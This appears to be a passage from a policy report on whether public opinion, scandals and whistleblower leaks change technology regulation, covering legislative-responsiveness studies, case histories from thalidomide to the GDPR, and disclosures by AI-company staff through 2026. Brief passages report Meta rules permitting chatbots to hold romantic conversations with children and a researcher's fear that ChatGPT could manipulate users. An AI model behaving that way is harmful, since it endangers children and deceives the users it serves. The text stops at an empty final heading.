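Adoption becomes more likely as support among the poor rises, both for proposals that the rich favor more than the poor do and for proposals that the poor favor more. But when the two sets of proposals are combined, the average chance of adoption is 30% at every level of support among the poor, so the poor seem to make no difference.

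But the views of the poor may really make no difference. Suppose support among the rich is always 20 points above or below support among the poor. Support among the rich is then 50%, 70%, 30% and 50% in the four rows, and the chance of adoption is always 5% plus half of that figure. A government that listened only to the rich would produce exactly this table.

Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot settle whether policy responds more to one income group than to another, so he analyses the public as a whole. He finds that policy change reflects the public's preferences even after accounting for the positions of business and other interest groups. This correlation suggests that public opinion may influence policy, but it has other possible explanations. Politicians may persuade the public to support what they already plan to do, or an event such as a recession may change the views of both.

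Income may not be the most important division among the public. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent and paid too little attention to party. Senators may respond mainly to the people who vote for their own party.

### Does Congress or the public lead?

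Laws pass infrequently and take years, so it is hard to tell what caused them. Lawmakers' attention to issues is easier to study, because researchers can date every tweet. "Who Leads? Who Follows?" (2019), by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, compared how members of Congress and several groups of the public tweeted about 100 topics in 2013 and 2014. Legislators were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, but they mainly followed their own supporters. Schiff summarises the study as finding that the general public did not lead legislators, while more attentive groups, including partisans, led them modestly.

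State legislators seem to behave similarly. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, reports that they respond both to national politicians and to people in their own states, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans. This favours a small group that speaks about AI constantly over a large majority that worries about it quietly.

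Such studies can show who tends to raise a subject first, but not whether legislators adopt the position their supporters want. A senator whose voters demand gun control may start tweeting about it in response and then vote against it.

### Five million tweets about AI

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, applied this approach to AI. He collected tweets by the public that used the hashtag #AI and all the tweets about AI he could find by members of Congress, from January 2017 to December 2019. He also collected 5,773 *New York Times* articles to represent the media.

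Schiff then sorted the messages by frame, meaning the aspect of AI they emphasised. The ethics frame covered social and ethical problems such as bias and threats to privacy. The innovation frame covered the economy and technological progress, and the competition frame covered international rivalry, especially with China. A message could belong to more than one frame or to none.

| | Tweets by the public | Tweets by members of Congress |
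|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 4,895,518 | 1,477 |
| Ethics | 242,804 (5%) | 413 (28%) |
| Innovation | 925,642 (19%) | 417 (28%) |
| Competition | 189,640 (4%) | 187 (13%) |

Members of Congress sent about 1.1 million tweets in those three years, but only roughly one in 750 was about AI, and more than half of the members who tweeted never mentioned it.

A computer did the sorting by searching for keywords. Schiff kept a keyword only if at least 75% of its uses in a sample fitted the frame, but some of the innovation keywords were very common, including "potential", "business" and words beginning with "chang". If someone tweeted that AI would change warfare for the worse, the tweet could be sorted into the innovation frame.

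**How the test works.** Public and congressional interest in AI could both grow for years without affecting each other, so it is not enough to observe that both lines on a graph go up. A time-series model deals with this by first predicting each week's figure from the previous weeks. Schiff used two kinds. One, called ARIMA, tests whether Congress tweets more about AI than its own past would suggest in the same weeks that the public does. The other, called vector autoregression, tests whether the public's tweets help to predict what Congress does later. With the two weeks of history that Schiff used, the equation for Congress is roughly:

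Cₜ = a + b₁Cₜ₋₁ + b₂Cₜ₋₂ + c₁Pₜ₋₁ + c₂Pₜ₋₂ + d₁Nₜ₋₁ + d₂Nₜ₋₂ + error

C is the number of tweets about AI from Congress, P the number from the public and N the number of newspaper articles. The subscripts give the week, so Pₜ₋₁ is the public's total in the previous week. Suppose that, based on Congress's past tweets and the news, we would predict seven tweets from Congress this week. If the public tweeted unusually often last week, and Congress tends to send eight or nine after such weeks, then the public's tweets improve the prediction and the *c* terms are positive. Similar equations for the public and the newspaper test for influence in the other directions.

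Schiff found that when the public's tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary fluctuation, Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI in the same week, 22% above its usual number. When the public tweeted more about innovation, Congress's tweets about innovation rose by 20%. The increase for ethics was 13%, which was not statistically significant, and the increase for competition was close to zero.

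Schiff gives some weight to the much smaller effect in the other direction, where a one-standard-deviation rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. But this contrast is weak evidence about who leads, because Congress usually sent about seven tweets about AI a week and the public about 31,000, and small counts vary much more in percentage terms. The two links were almost equally significant statistically, as expected if they were largely the same link measured twice.

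The vector autoregression is better evidence about whether the public or Congress leads, because it uses earlier weeks to predict later ones. In it, public attention predicted congressional attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not to ethics or competition. The public's tweets accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI, while Congress had no such effect on the public.

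One data series can help predict another without causing it. If a company announced a new AI system, enthusiasts might tweet about it within days, while congressional staff might take another week to respond. The public would appear to lead Congress even if both were reacting to the company. Schiff acknowledges that his methods can support only limited causal claims, and his models leave out elections and major events.

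Schiff's results also do not rule out public influence on the ethics of AI, even though the study did not detect any. The estimates were 0.26 extra tweets a week for ethics and 0.46 for innovation, each with a margin of error of nearly 0.4, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

Congress became more interested in ethics over the period. The ethics frame grew from almost none of its AI tweets to around half, while among the public it rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Academics and campaigners may have reached Congress directly, without a surge of interest from the wider public. Schiff also suggests that policymakers may listen only to messages they already like, or that people who tweeted about AI then were more excited about innovation than worried about ethics.

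Schiff expects people who use the hashtag #AI to be younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than other Americans, though he points out that people who contact their representatives are also unrepresentative in similar ways.

Most importantly, the data in Schiff's study end almost three years before ChatGPT. Few voters had talked to an AI system then, and nobody was asking Congress to ban superintelligence. The results are evidence that public attention to AI could spread to Congress even when AI was obscure. They cannot show how Congress responds now that most Americans have an opinion about AI, or whether more tweets ever led to more votes.

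### Experiments on legislators

Researchers can rule out shared causes by choosing at random which legislators hear from the public. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson did this in "Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?" (2011). In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's governor called a special legislative session to consider his spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents than legislators who weren't sent the results.

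The legislators who received the results were chosen at random, so the difference in votes is strong evidence that the information caused it. The difference also implies that some legislators had failed to follow their constituents' wishes only because they did not know them.

New Mexico was a favourable place to find such an effect. Its legislators were unpaid and had few staff, so they probably had little other information about opinion in their districts. A US senator who already has private polls might learn nothing from another. The vote was also on a single spending package, and legislators may be less willing to change sides when their party or a wealthy industry has a firm position.

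Still, many legislators may know just as little about local opinion on AI. A national poll of 1,500 people includes only three or four from a typical congressional district. Researchers could repeat the experiment by surveying voters about an AI bill and giving the results to half of a state's legislators. This would test public influence much more directly than studies based on tweets.

The closest existing experiment on AI tested persuasion by an outside organisation instead. In Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators in late 2021. Each legislator received one of six messages at random:

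- Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China.
- Others offered expert information, with a fact sheet.
- Legislators in the control group received only basic background on the think tank.

The stories and the expert information emphasised either ethics, or economics and geopolitics. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether the recipient clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

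Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control message, and stories raised it by 34%, so stories were at least as effective as facts even on a technical subject. In both parties, messages about ethics did as well as messages about economics. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed AI laws, or if their legislature had more staff and resources.

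The result for ethics is hard to reconcile with the idea that Congress listens to the public only about innovation. State legislators may differ from members of Congress, or politicians may read about the ethics of AI when a respectable organisation writes to them but not when strangers tweet about it. The experiment is more reliable evidence of cause and effect than the other study, since legislators did not choose which email they received.

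But the experiment measured a very small effect of a very small intervention. If 10 in 100 recipients engaged with the control message, a 34% increase would mean only three or four more, and an assistant may have done the clicking. The emails contained no information about what voters wanted. Nobody tracked whether the recipients later voted differently, so the experiment does not show that any attention would last until a vote. It does show that a good story can get a legislator's attention, which helps to explain why a whistleblower with a vivid account might succeed where a statistical report fails.

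### What officials say about AI

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Of these legislators, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When they had to choose between two statements, 73% chose the one that said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the one that said its benefits were tremendous and its risks fairly easy to address.

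The parties differed more about how to regulate. Most Democrats (67%) chose formal government regulation, but only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and members of the public somewhat higher. Democrats ranked academics, the federal government and international bodies higher than Republicans did.

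Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it. They resembled legislators in general in sex and experience, but a larger share were Republicans, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Politicians also have an obvious reason to say that they listen to the public.

Jacobson and colleagues therefore also examined how states passed AI laws. In 2021, Colorado considered a bill on insurers' use of algorithms. Insurance associations testified against it, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified in favour of a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for it. The academics may have persuaded them. But the bills also differed in subject and in which companies opposed them, so two cases cannot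 show why those Republicans voted differently.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

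The public became more worried about AI over the same period. Officials may have been following their voters, or both may have reacted separately to ChatGPT. Researchers cannot tell which from two national averages. They would need to know whether officials changed their minds more in places where voters had become more worried.

In the same surveys, 52% of local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt adequately informed. The New Mexico experiment suggests that officials like these might respond if told what their constituents think. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics suggests that they would also depend heavily on companies for expertise, and companies can afford to meet with them more often.

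## How outcry and leaks shaped the regulation of earlier technologies

Researchers cannot run experiments on rare and dramatic events such as nuclear accidents, so the best evidence about their effects comes from case histories, in which a historian or political scientist reconstructs how one event led, or failed to lead, to a change in the law. The five cases below come up often in arguments about regulating new technology. Popular accounts of them tend to overstate the effect of the outcry because they leave out what governments were already doing.

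### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for working out what caused an outcome in a single case. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for people who evaluate education programmes, lists seven steps. Two of them matter most here:

- **Dating each step.** If a clause was already in a draft before a scandal, the scandal did not put it there, though it may have helped the clause survive.
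- **Asking what would have happened without the event.** Nobody can observe this, so researchers look at where things were heading just before it. They might compare drafts, count likely votes or read what officials were telling each other the previous week.

Researchers also need to look for evidence that would distinguish between rival explanations. One kind of test checks for something that must be true if an explanation is right. For example, if a scandal changed a senator's vote, she must have heard about it before voting. Evidence that she hadn't would seriously weaken the explanation, but evidence that she had would prove little, since she may have ignored the scandal.

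Other evidence is more like a smoking gun. A private letter in which the senator tells a colleague that she is switching sides because of the scandal would strongly support the explanation. A public speech giving the same reason would be much weaker evidence, because politicians like to be seen listening to voters. Failing to find smoking-gun evidence weakens an explanation but doesn't rule it out, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods.

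### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on the industry in 1959, mainly because he thought drugs cost too much. His 1961 bill would have required proof that drugs worked and limited the patents that kept prices high. In June 1962, administration officials and the staff of senior senators agreed on a much weaker version without telling him.

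In 1957, a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, and the company withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had repeatedly refused to approve it because she found the safety data inadequate. The American firm seeking approval had nevertheless given it to more than a thousand doctors to try on their patients.

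*Time* reported the birth defects caused by thalidomide in February 1962, and Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had investigated them in Germany, warned a congressional subcommittee in May. Neither did much for Senator Kefauver's drug bill. Then, on 15 July, after a tip from Kefauver's staff, *The Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's front-page story about Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve the drug. The facts about the birth defects were months old, but the story added an American heroine, and Kefauver's staff wanted to use it to pass his bill.

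Within weeks, President Kennedy asked for a stronger bill. The Senate committee, which had approved a weak version in July, approved a tougher one in August. The Senate passed it unanimously, and Kennedy signed the final law on 10 October, 87 days after Mintz's story.

Without thalidomide, Congress would probably still have passed a drug law, but a weaker one. Kennedy had already asked for better drug laws in March, and the weakened bill was moving through Congress. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter adds that FDA officials had begun to consider drugs' effectiveness well before the law required it. There is a very good case that thalidomide strengthened the law, because the same committee produced two versions of the bill about a month apart, and it is hard to think of anything else in those weeks that would explain the difference.

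The law was only loosely related to the scandal. Thalidomide was dangerous, but existing safety rules had narrowly kept it off the American market. The law's most important new requirement was proof that drugs work, which Kefauver had wanted all along. His proposed limits on patents failed despite the outcry. But the outcry helped produce a rule that doctors testing experimental drugs must usually get their patients' consent, which addressed a problem in the thalidomide trials.

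The law's quick passage also doesn't show that it was wise. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers have disputed this, and a process-tracing study of how the law passed could not settle the disagreement.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group of leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines. Researchers who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, but no law required anyone else to.

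Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in Cambridge. Two of its biologists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, objected, and a local weekly newspaper reported the dispute. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. In July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier work, which it later extended.

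The city manager then appointed a citizens' board that included a nurse, an engineer and a man who sold heating oil, but nobody who did this kind of research. They questioned scientists from both sides for months. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the experiments, on stricter terms than the NIH required. They wanted a local committee to oversee the work, and they wanted everyone in the city, including privately funded laboratories, to follow the NIH guidelines. The council put these terms into law in February.

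The board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Critics of AI companies now make a very similar argument. The Cambridge process is a reasonable example of democratic authorisation. Residents did not individually consent, but people who would bear the risk studied it, set terms and had their elected council adopt them.

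Without the outcry, Harvard's scientists would probably have done much the same experiments, but sooner and without city oversight. The rules would have been fairly similar, because Harvard depended on federal grants and had to follow the NIH guidelines anyway. The dispute made the most difference to private laboratories, which became important a few years later when biotechnology companies began moving to Cambridge. The local law evidently did not drive them away, and the city is now one of the industry's main centres.

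Members of Congress introduced a series of bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and new evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared. The alarm did produce a law in Cambridge, where the city council could act much faster than Congress and the mayor enjoyed fighting Harvard.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but well over 100,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. In May tens of thousands of protesters marched in Washington.

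Orders for new reactors in the United States fell sharply before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending construction. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered from 1974 onwards. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected after the 1973 oil crisis, while building costs and interest rates had risen. In a 2013 review in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey also found that costs and cancellations had been rising well before the accident.

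Three Mile Island may still have prevented a recovery, and it made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete. It clearly changed safety regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had set up in 1974, already had the power to make rules and needed no new statute. It temporarily stopped issuing operating licences, demanded better training and control rooms, and in August 1980 required workable emergency plans around every plant. Many of these changes addressed specific failures at Three Mile Island, so they are hard to explain without the accident.

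It is much harder to say whether the technical changes depended on the outcry. A utility had just lost a nearly new reactor, which gave other utilities a financial reason to avoid the same mistake. They set up their own safety institute in December 1979. Regulators and companies might have made many of the changes even if the public had barely noticed the accident.

The emergency planning rule gave the public more power. The Shoreham plant on Long Island needed an evacuation plan, but in 1983 the county government concluded that no evacuation would work and refused to take part. The owner finished the plant at a cost of billions of dollars but never ran it commercially.

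Insiders had warned about the problem before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors, wrote in February 1978 that the company should tell its customers how to avoid this, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took his concerns about the Ohio plant to two of the commissioners six days before the accident.

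Both men were right and had evidence, but neither had gone to the press. A newspaper story in 1978 might have forced the company to act, or readers might have ignored a technical argument about valves.

### Snowden and the General Data Protection Regulation

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace the European Union's 1995 data protection law, which predated Google. The draft required companies to get people's explicit consent before collecting their data and allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide income. To become law, it needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate.

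For the next 17 months, companies seemed to be winning. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, describes how technology firms hired former politicians and officials to lobby in Brussels. Facebook's team was led by Erika Mann, who had served in the European Parliament for 15 years. American diplomats also argued the companies' case. Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman report on the political science site Good Authority (2018) that some members of the Parliament copied companies' suggestions word for word into their amendments.

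By May 2013 the Parliament's lead committee had more than 3,000 amendments and had postponed its vote. Jan Albrecht, the Green politician who was steering the law through the Parliament, feared that the amendments would only "water down existing law". On 6 June Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, could only insist that protection must not fall below its 1995 level.

The next day, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described a programme for obtaining data from companies including Microsoft, Google and Facebook. More documents followed for months. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers from the EU's five largest countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled.

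The companies' American connections had helped them in Brussels but now hurt them. In *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (2019), Kalyanpur and Newman argue that public attention especially weakens foreign firms, because European institutions do not want to appear controlled by outsiders. Even European companies that had lobbied alongside the Americans lost credibility. Many firms had wanted to drop the duty to notify customers of data breaches, for example, but the final law included strong notification rules. *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, a conference paper, makes the same argument using leaked business position papers and five parts of the law.

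Conservative members who had been open to the industry's arguments began calling for a clause against NSA surveillance. Albrecht said that, to everyone's surprise, the committee accepted his proposals for stronger privacy in two hours. In March 2014 the full Parliament approved its version by 621 votes to about ten.

The warnings from Albrecht and Reding are useful because they came just before the leak, so neither could have shaped the story to fit Snowden's disclosures. The warnings are not neutral, though. To rally their supporters, politicians in charge of a bill often say it is in danger, and not all of the 3,000 amendments would have weakened the law. Campaigners give a similar account. *The four year battle for the protection of your data* (2018), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, credits the victory to Albrecht's determined team and Snowden, even though the group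 had good reason to emphasise its own work.

Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, attribute the drafting of the GDPR to data protection advocates inside the European Commission, whose position existing institutions had strengthened, rather than to Snowden. They credit his leaks with stopping politicians from weakening the law between 2013 and 2016.

Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, also seriously challenges the claim that Snowden saved the law. He compared successive versions of it with what lobbyists had asked for. He agrees that Snowden turned the Parliament around, but finds little effect on the Council, which mostly sided with business. The final law resembled the Council's position more than the Parliament's. If this is right, Rossi's account stops too early, because it ends with the Parliament's vote in March 2014, and the two institutions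 adopted the final law in April 2016.

The argument is partly about which clauses matter most. The Parliament wanted fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, the Council wanted 2%, and they settled on 4%, closer to the Parliament's figure. After the leaks, Angela Merkel publicly called for stronger privacy rules, although her government had been among the fiercest opponents of the GDPR. Hildén's comparison suggests that national governments changed their speeches more than their negotiating positions. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict this, since the Council does much of its bargaining in private and the headlines had faded by 2015.

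The EU would probably have passed a data protection law without Snowden, but a weaker one. As with thalidomide, the law also dealt with a somewhat different problem from the one that had angered people. Snowden exposed spying by governments, while the GDPR mostly restricts companies and leaves national security to the member states. John Higgins, the head of an industry group, complained about this mismatch. He was hardly impartial, but he had a point. In June 2015, the US Congress ended one of the programmes Snowden had exposed, the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

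### Frances Haugen's documents on two continents

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on internal Facebook documents. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied thousands of pages, revealed in October that she was the source and testified to the US Senate. In one document, company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

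This case is unusually helpful because two governments received the same evidence about the same company at the same time.

The European Commission proposed its Digital Services Act in December 2020, nine months before the first story based on Haugen's disclosures. The proposal already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits and give data to outside researchers, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021, negotiators reached a deal the following April, and the EU adopted the law in October 2022. The final text added a ban on using children's personal data to target advertising at them, but some members of the Parliament had been campaigning against targeted advertising before her disclosures. She may have strengthened their position, but the law would very probably have passed without her.

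In the United States, senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act four months after her testimony. The bill would give platforms a duty of care, which MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026) describes as using "reasonable care" to avoid harming children. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it, and the sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025.

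The bill made some progress in 2026:

- In June the White House offered to help pass it, along with other online safety measures, if Congress blocked state AI laws in return, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.
- Later that month the House passed its own children's safety bill by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explains that it asks platforms for "reasonable policies" against certain harms but leaves out the duty of care, so the Senate bill's supporters opposed it.
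- In August a Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act unanimously, according to Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

In October, campaigners were still asking Congress to pass it (CT Mirror, *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*, 2026). In November, senators hoped to attach a different measure, on lawsuits by victims of online abuse, to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start over again.

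Lobbying is only one reason for the delay. Critics think that a duty of care might violate the First Amendment and that fear of lawsuits could lead platforms to remove lawful material. People who agree that Instagram harms some children can reasonably disagree about these objections. Both chambers have voted for legislation, but they disagree about how strict it should be.

The documents may have mattered more to prosecutors than to Congress. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and dozens of states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2023. By October 2026 Meta had agreed to what CT Mirror called a landmark settlement, with some of the money going to Connecticut. Internal documents are very good evidence of what a company knew, which a court case needs. They are less useful for persuading a legislator who already agrees there is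 a problem but dislikes the proposed solution.

Having a law ready probably helped Europe act, but Europe and America differ in many other ways. Facebook is a foreign company in Europe but not in America, which matters if Kalyanpur and Newman are right, and European legislators do not have to worry about the First Amendment.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What was ready beforehand | Evidence | Time until new rules |
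|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A bill, recently weakened | Injured children and medical reports | 3 months |
| Cambridge | Federal safety guidelines | Scientists' warnings, but no injuries | 7 months |
| Three Mile Island | A regulator with power to make rules | The accident itself | 17 months to the emergency planning rule |
| Snowden and the GDPR | A proposal under negotiation | Leaked documents | 34 months |
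| Haugen and the Digital Services Act | A proposal under negotiation | Leaked documents | 13 months |
| Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act | No bill close to passing | The same leaked documents | No law after five years |

In every case that led to new rules, someone had a proposal or the power to make rules before the event. This fits Kingdon's multiple streams theory, in which a crisis helps most when a solution is already available. But having a bill ready is not enough. The Kids Online Safety Act has been ready since 2022 and has not become law, despite several more scandals about children and social media.

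Leaked documents do not explain why most of these cases changed regulation and one did not. Thalidomide led to the fastest law without any leaks, while the thousands of pages Haugen leaked have not yet led to a federal law. Documents seem to matter most when a company or government could otherwise deny the facts. Nobody could deny that a reactor had melted, but officials might have dismissed Snowden's claims about secret programmes if he had not had the files.

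The times in the last column can mislead. Measuring from a scandal to a law's signing tends to credit the scandal with years of earlier work. The Digital Services Act, for example, looks quick only because the count starts with Haugen's disclosures, when negotiators had already been working for nine months. The GDPR looks slow, but the Parliament changed direction within months, and companies then had until May 2018 to comply.

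### The cases nobody remembers

People remember thalidomide because Congress passed a law, and are much less likely to remember a scandal that filled newspapers for two weeks but changed nothing. This is selection bias, an error that arises when researchers' choice of cases depends on the outcome they want to explain. "How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get" (1990), by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, is the classic warning about it.

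Suppose 10 of 100 serious disclosures lead to new laws, and historians write one book about each of eight successes and two failures. Someone who reads all 10 books will find that disclosures led to laws 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

The same problem affects the apparent importance of a ready bill. Suppose all 10 successes had one, but so did 60 of the 90 failures. A ready bill would then be necessary for success, but only 10 of the 70 disclosures with one (14%) would have led to a law. Studying only the successes could not reveal this low rate.

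Even enormous public outcry can fail to produce regulation, as it famously did in Congress after the Sandy Hook shooting. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at the elementary school in Connecticut. Polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, and senators from both parties wrote a bill to extend them. In April 2013 the bill received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Gun owners who opposed it were well organised, and many senators feared them. New York and several other states did pass stricter laws, so a study of Congress alone would miss part of the outcry's effect.

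Warnings that never became public are even harder to count. Historians know about Dunn's memo because a presidential commission searched for it after Three Mile Island. If the valve had not stuck open, the memo would probably still be unknown, like others of its kind. A fairer study would begin with a complete set of warnings, such as every safety concern that inspectors raised in one year, and track each one whether or not anything happened. Researchers could do the same with reports from AI company insiders if they start the list before they know which reports will matter.

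## Disclosures from inside AI companies and what followed

Since May 2024, current and former staff of AI companies have made at least seven disclosures that drew wide attention. Some included documents, and others were personal warnings from people who had worked on the most advanced models. The documents led to quick but narrow changes at the companies concerned. The most widely read warning, Jacob Coxon's in September 2026, alarmed Congress, but the House recessed without voting on any frontier AI bill.

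### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says the terms covered even criticism based on public facts.

Sam Altman apologised the next day and said he had not known about the threat to take back equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity and released most of them from the promise. It is hard to think of any cause other than the disclosures for such a fast reversal, and the leaked documents made denial difficult.

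Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, even though he believed refusing would cost his family most of its wealth. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks, to create anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and to let employees go public if those channels failed. They argued that existing whistleblower law was not enough because it focused on illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the dangers they feared.

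The letter described no new incident, and its influence is harder to trace. Bullock and Arnold think the dispute over the exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that AI insiders needed protection. In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a bill to provide it.

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms. The SEC rarely comments on complaints, so outsiders know about this one only because a copy reached a newspaper, and they cannot tell whether the agency looked into it.

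### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's AI chatbots could say and allowed them to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. The company confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, so the change came before most people knew about the rule.

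Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. Later that month 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety, and in September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they protect young users of their chatbots.

The leak clearly caused the deletion and Hawley's investigation. How much it contributed to the rest is less certain, because a lawsuit may also have had an influence. In late August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. California passed a law on companion chatbots that September, but its sponsor had introduced the bill in January, before the leak.

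### Warnings in February and July 2026

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on X. The American Bazaar quoted his warning that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of interconnected crises. He also wrote that, in his experience, acting on one's values was very difficult. He gave no example, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving.

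Two days later Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, explained her resignation in *The New York Times*. She objected to the company's advertising strategy and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Her complaint was far more specific than Sharma's. *Entrepreneur* treated both resignations as part of a wave of departures that included two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but quoted no safety concern from either co-founder. People leave start-ups for many reasons, so counting every departure as a warning exaggerates how many insiders are alarmed.

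In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Lichtenberg thinks neither this letter nor the earlier resignations produced a political response like the one in September. Many of the signatories were far more senior than Coxon, who posted alone. But because they included senior executives, journalists could not present the letter as a rebellion.

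### What Jacob Coxon said

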